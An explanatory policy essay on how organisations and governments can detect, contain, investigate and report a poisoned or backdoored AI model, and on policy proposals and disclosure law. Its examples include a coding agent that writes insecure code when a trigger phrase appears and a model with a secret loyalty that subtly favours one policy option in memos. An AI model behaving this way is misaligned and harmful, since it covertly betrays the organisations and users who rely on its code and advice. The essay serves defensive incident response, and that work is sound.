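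A security team dealing with a compromised model could start with the chapter on responding to incidents in *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026). The guide builds on an earlier review of 52 AI guidance documents, which set many goals but gave few details on how to meet them. Crichton, Reddy and Ji have collected over 1,200 resources that are more practical.

### Confirming the finding and limiting the damage

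Suppose a bank suspects that its coding agent writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. If the hash of the model's weights no longer matches that of the approved version, the file has been changed or damaged. If the hashes match, the cause may lie in the training, and the bank has to test the model's behaviour.

NCSC-NZ recommends testing a model's performance regularly and monitoring its inputs and outputs. It warns that an unexpected result may indicate poisoning or only drift, a gradual change in the model's performance, but gives no procedure for telling them apart. The dispute over Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next showed how hard it can be to establish the cause of odd behaviour.

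The bank shouldn't wait for proof of intent before it acts, because insecure code is dangerous whether or not anyone intended it. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it from all customers at once, but each user of an open-weight model has to find and stop their own copies. A registry of approved model versions, which NCSC-NZ recommends, would make this quicker. If the bank can't rule out a compromise but still needs the model, it can limit the harm by monitoring the model's actions and restricting its permissions.

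### Keeping evidence and finding a replacement

Before anyone deletes or retrains the model, the bank should save an exact copy of the weights, along with the prompts, answers and logs. It should also save the harness and its settings, because some of the backdoors in *Kerkoporta* worked in only one coding tool. Ordinary procedures for preserving evidence cover files and logs, but the joint guide doesn't list what to keep from a compromised model.

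A customer of a hosted service can save only its own records of its exchanges with the model, because the provider has the weights. NCSC-NZ suggests writing audit rights and continuity requirements into contracts. These terms will be much easier to negotiate before an incident than during one.

The guide also advises testing each new version before approving it. It doesn't explain how to choose a replacement that is unrelated to the compromised model. An older version, or another company's fine-tune of the same base model, may have the same backdoor. The bank also can't count on getting its own model back soon, because no one can yet show that a repair has removed a backdoor, and retraining may mean starting again. It would be sensible for the bank to have an unrelated model tested and ready.

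### Checking what the model has produced

Code that a compromised model wrote keeps running after the model is withdrawn. In the fictional attack that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, a poisoned coding agent is in use for nine months before its developer notices. The agent has added so few vulnerabilities that its code looks no worse than other AI-written code. Nobody can tell which code is safe, so the government and companies rewrite years of infrastructure.

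A real review might be less drastic. If investigators know the trigger, they can search the logs for it and review the code written in those sessions first. This requires logs that record which version of the model answered each request. Searching for the trigger would help less in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, where the triggers are common features of American software, and hardly at all with a secret loyalty.

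CISA recommends using software bills of materials to find affected components when someone discloses a flaw, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). These lists of a program's components don't usually record which model wrote each one, so the bank would need to label AI-written code itself.

Advice is even harder to review than code. FAI points out that congressional staff use AI models for background research, bill summaries and first drafts of memos. A model with a secret loyalty could favor one policy option by listing it first in a memo, and a reviewer who checked every sentence might find nothing false.

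### Can a poisoned model be identified and recalled?

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, the CVE programme can give it a public number that security tools and warnings refer to. Deliberate tampering can get a number too. In 2024, the backdoor planted in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, received the number CVE-2024-3094.

Assigning a CVE number to a poisoned model file with a known name and hash seems possible in principle, though it is unclear how the CVE programme would treat a behaviour learned in training. Deciding which files the number covers is harder. A CVE record lists the affected products and versions, so someone would have to test compressed copies and fine-tunes, often under new names, to find out which had inherited the backdoor.

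Publishing the trigger in the warning lets users test their copies, but also shows attackers how to exploit every copy still in use. A developer could first publish only the hashes of the affected files, which would help users with exact copies but not those with altered ones.

Hubs can't recall a compromised model once people have downloaded it. Hugging Face can take down a repository, which stops new downloads from that page, but it can't delete files from users' computers. It also lets people download most models without logging in, so it has no complete list of people to warn. CISA has urged platforms that distribute models to work towards the security principles it helped write for software package repositories. Better security at the hub would make it harder to publish a bad model there, but wouldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

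### Who has to be told?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to have appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). The Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect later than those for general-purpose models.

The duty to report is separate, and depends mainly on whether harm has occurred. Providers of high-risk systems, and of the most capable general-purpose models, must report "serious incidents" to the authorities. The Act defines these by their results, such as death, serious property damage or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that finds a backdoor before anyone has used it may therefore have no duty to report it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also promise to report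 serious cybersecurity breaches. That should cover an intruder changing the weights, but perhaps not poisoned data collected in a web crawl.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has a similar limit. It requires developers to report unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights if this results in death or injury. Neither law gives someone who downloaded an open-weight model a simple right to be told about every backdoor its developer finds.

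For many business customers, the contract may therefore matter more than the law, and they should follow NCSC-NZ's advice to require suppliers to report incidents. Developers can also voluntarily report incidents to the government. CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook explains how to share AI-related security information with the agency and its partners.

### What has come of the IAPS proposals?

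Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government take four actions, mainly to prevent and detect compromises. One of them would also help developers warn each other.

Their first proposal is for red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, while private specialists would try to poison models on separate test equipment. The specialists would begin with full access and get less in each round, to show how much protection the developer needs. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

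The proposal is based on Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American military networks and infrastructure. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses and eventually led to the creation of US Cyber Command. Banerjee and Aarne say they don't know how to run a realistic test of poison introduced during pre-training, because the poison has to survive the rest of development. It is unclear whether any agency has adopted the proposal.

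The second proposal is a voluntary NIST standard for frontier developers, with three levels of protection:

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Attackers' budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 experienced professionals, or insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | About 100 specialists working for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | About 1,000 people working for several years | Approaching $1 billion |

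NIST was already adapting its general cybersecurity framework to AI and released a preliminary draft in December 2025. Banerjee and Aarne's version would be more specific, covering data records, approval by several people and checks on the weights in use. They concede that the upper two levels need more research before anyone could implement them.

The third proposal, an information-sharing centre for AI (AI-ISAC), is the most relevant to incident response. Developers would report attacks to one another and to the security agencies, which would share intelligence about the attackers in return. The White House had already called for such a centre in its AI Action Plan, but Banerjee and Aarne object that the planned centre would serve infrastructure companies that use AI rather than the companies that develop it. They also want legal protection for developers who share details of poisoning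 attacks, since antitrust law may not clearly allow such sharing.

The centre was still in development in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). An official said the government didn't want to duplicate what private companies might already have. In July the White House set up a different group, in which AI developers, banks, hospitals and other essential services share software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). This group isn't a channel for reporting that an AI model is itself compromised.

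Legal protection for companies that share threat information looks no closer. The Department of Homeland Security has revived a council for sharing threats to infrastructure, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that its charter drops the liability protections that companies valued in the old one. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) adds that the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information was close to expiring in November. Companies that fear lawsuits will probably be slow to tell competitors about a poisoned model.

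CISA may also struggle to lead this work. A source told Axios that the agency was short of resources and leadership (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). A report covered in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) recommended that CISA lead the protection of models and data centres. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that by November the White House had left the agency out of public discussions of the new task force.

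The last proposal is to start new programmes at the government's advanced research agencies, such as IARPA. Three programme managers would work on detecting subverted models, securing the systems that train them, and controlling models that nobody can fully trust. Banerjee and Aarne suggest an office in the San Francisco Bay Area and part-time posts to attract researchers who wouldn't move to Washington. The detection programme would build on TrojAI, whose last round on language models left plenty to do. It is unclear whether any agency has started these programmes.

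### Should governments bar Chinese open-weight models?

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (announced in House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Its 12 recommendations include a bill of materials for AI and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

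The chairmen warn that the models will be hard to remove once companies depend on them. In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace. Smalley reports them as warning that removal would take several years and billions of dollars, but they give those figures for earlier Chinese technology and say that replacing AI models can take months. They expect models to be harder to find than equipment, because people can rename and adapt a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

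This is a good reason to keep an inventory, whatever one thinks of the ban. A ban would reduce the risk that a developer under Beijing's influence had tampered with its own model, but it wouldn't stop outsiders from poisoning an American developer's training data. A contractor could also break the ban unknowingly by using a renamed copy of a banned model. Comparing weights can reveal some of these copies, but not those in products whose weights are private.

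Companies have good reasons to use open-weight models. The chairmen acknowledged in a July letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that such models can be capable, cheaper and easier to customise. Some in Congress want to offer an American alternative, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

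The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) argues that open tools and models give defenders more visibility and control. Anyone with the weights can run Microsoft's scanner, preserve the exact file as evidence and keep the provider from swapping it unnoticed. Customers of a closed service can't do any of this and have to rely on the provider's investigation.

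Inspection has limits, though, because the weights don't reveal what the developer trained the model on. According to Help Net Security, CISA advises organisations to treat an open model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance, and to apply stricter risk controls, if they can't examine its training data and process. This advice applies equally to American and Chinese models.
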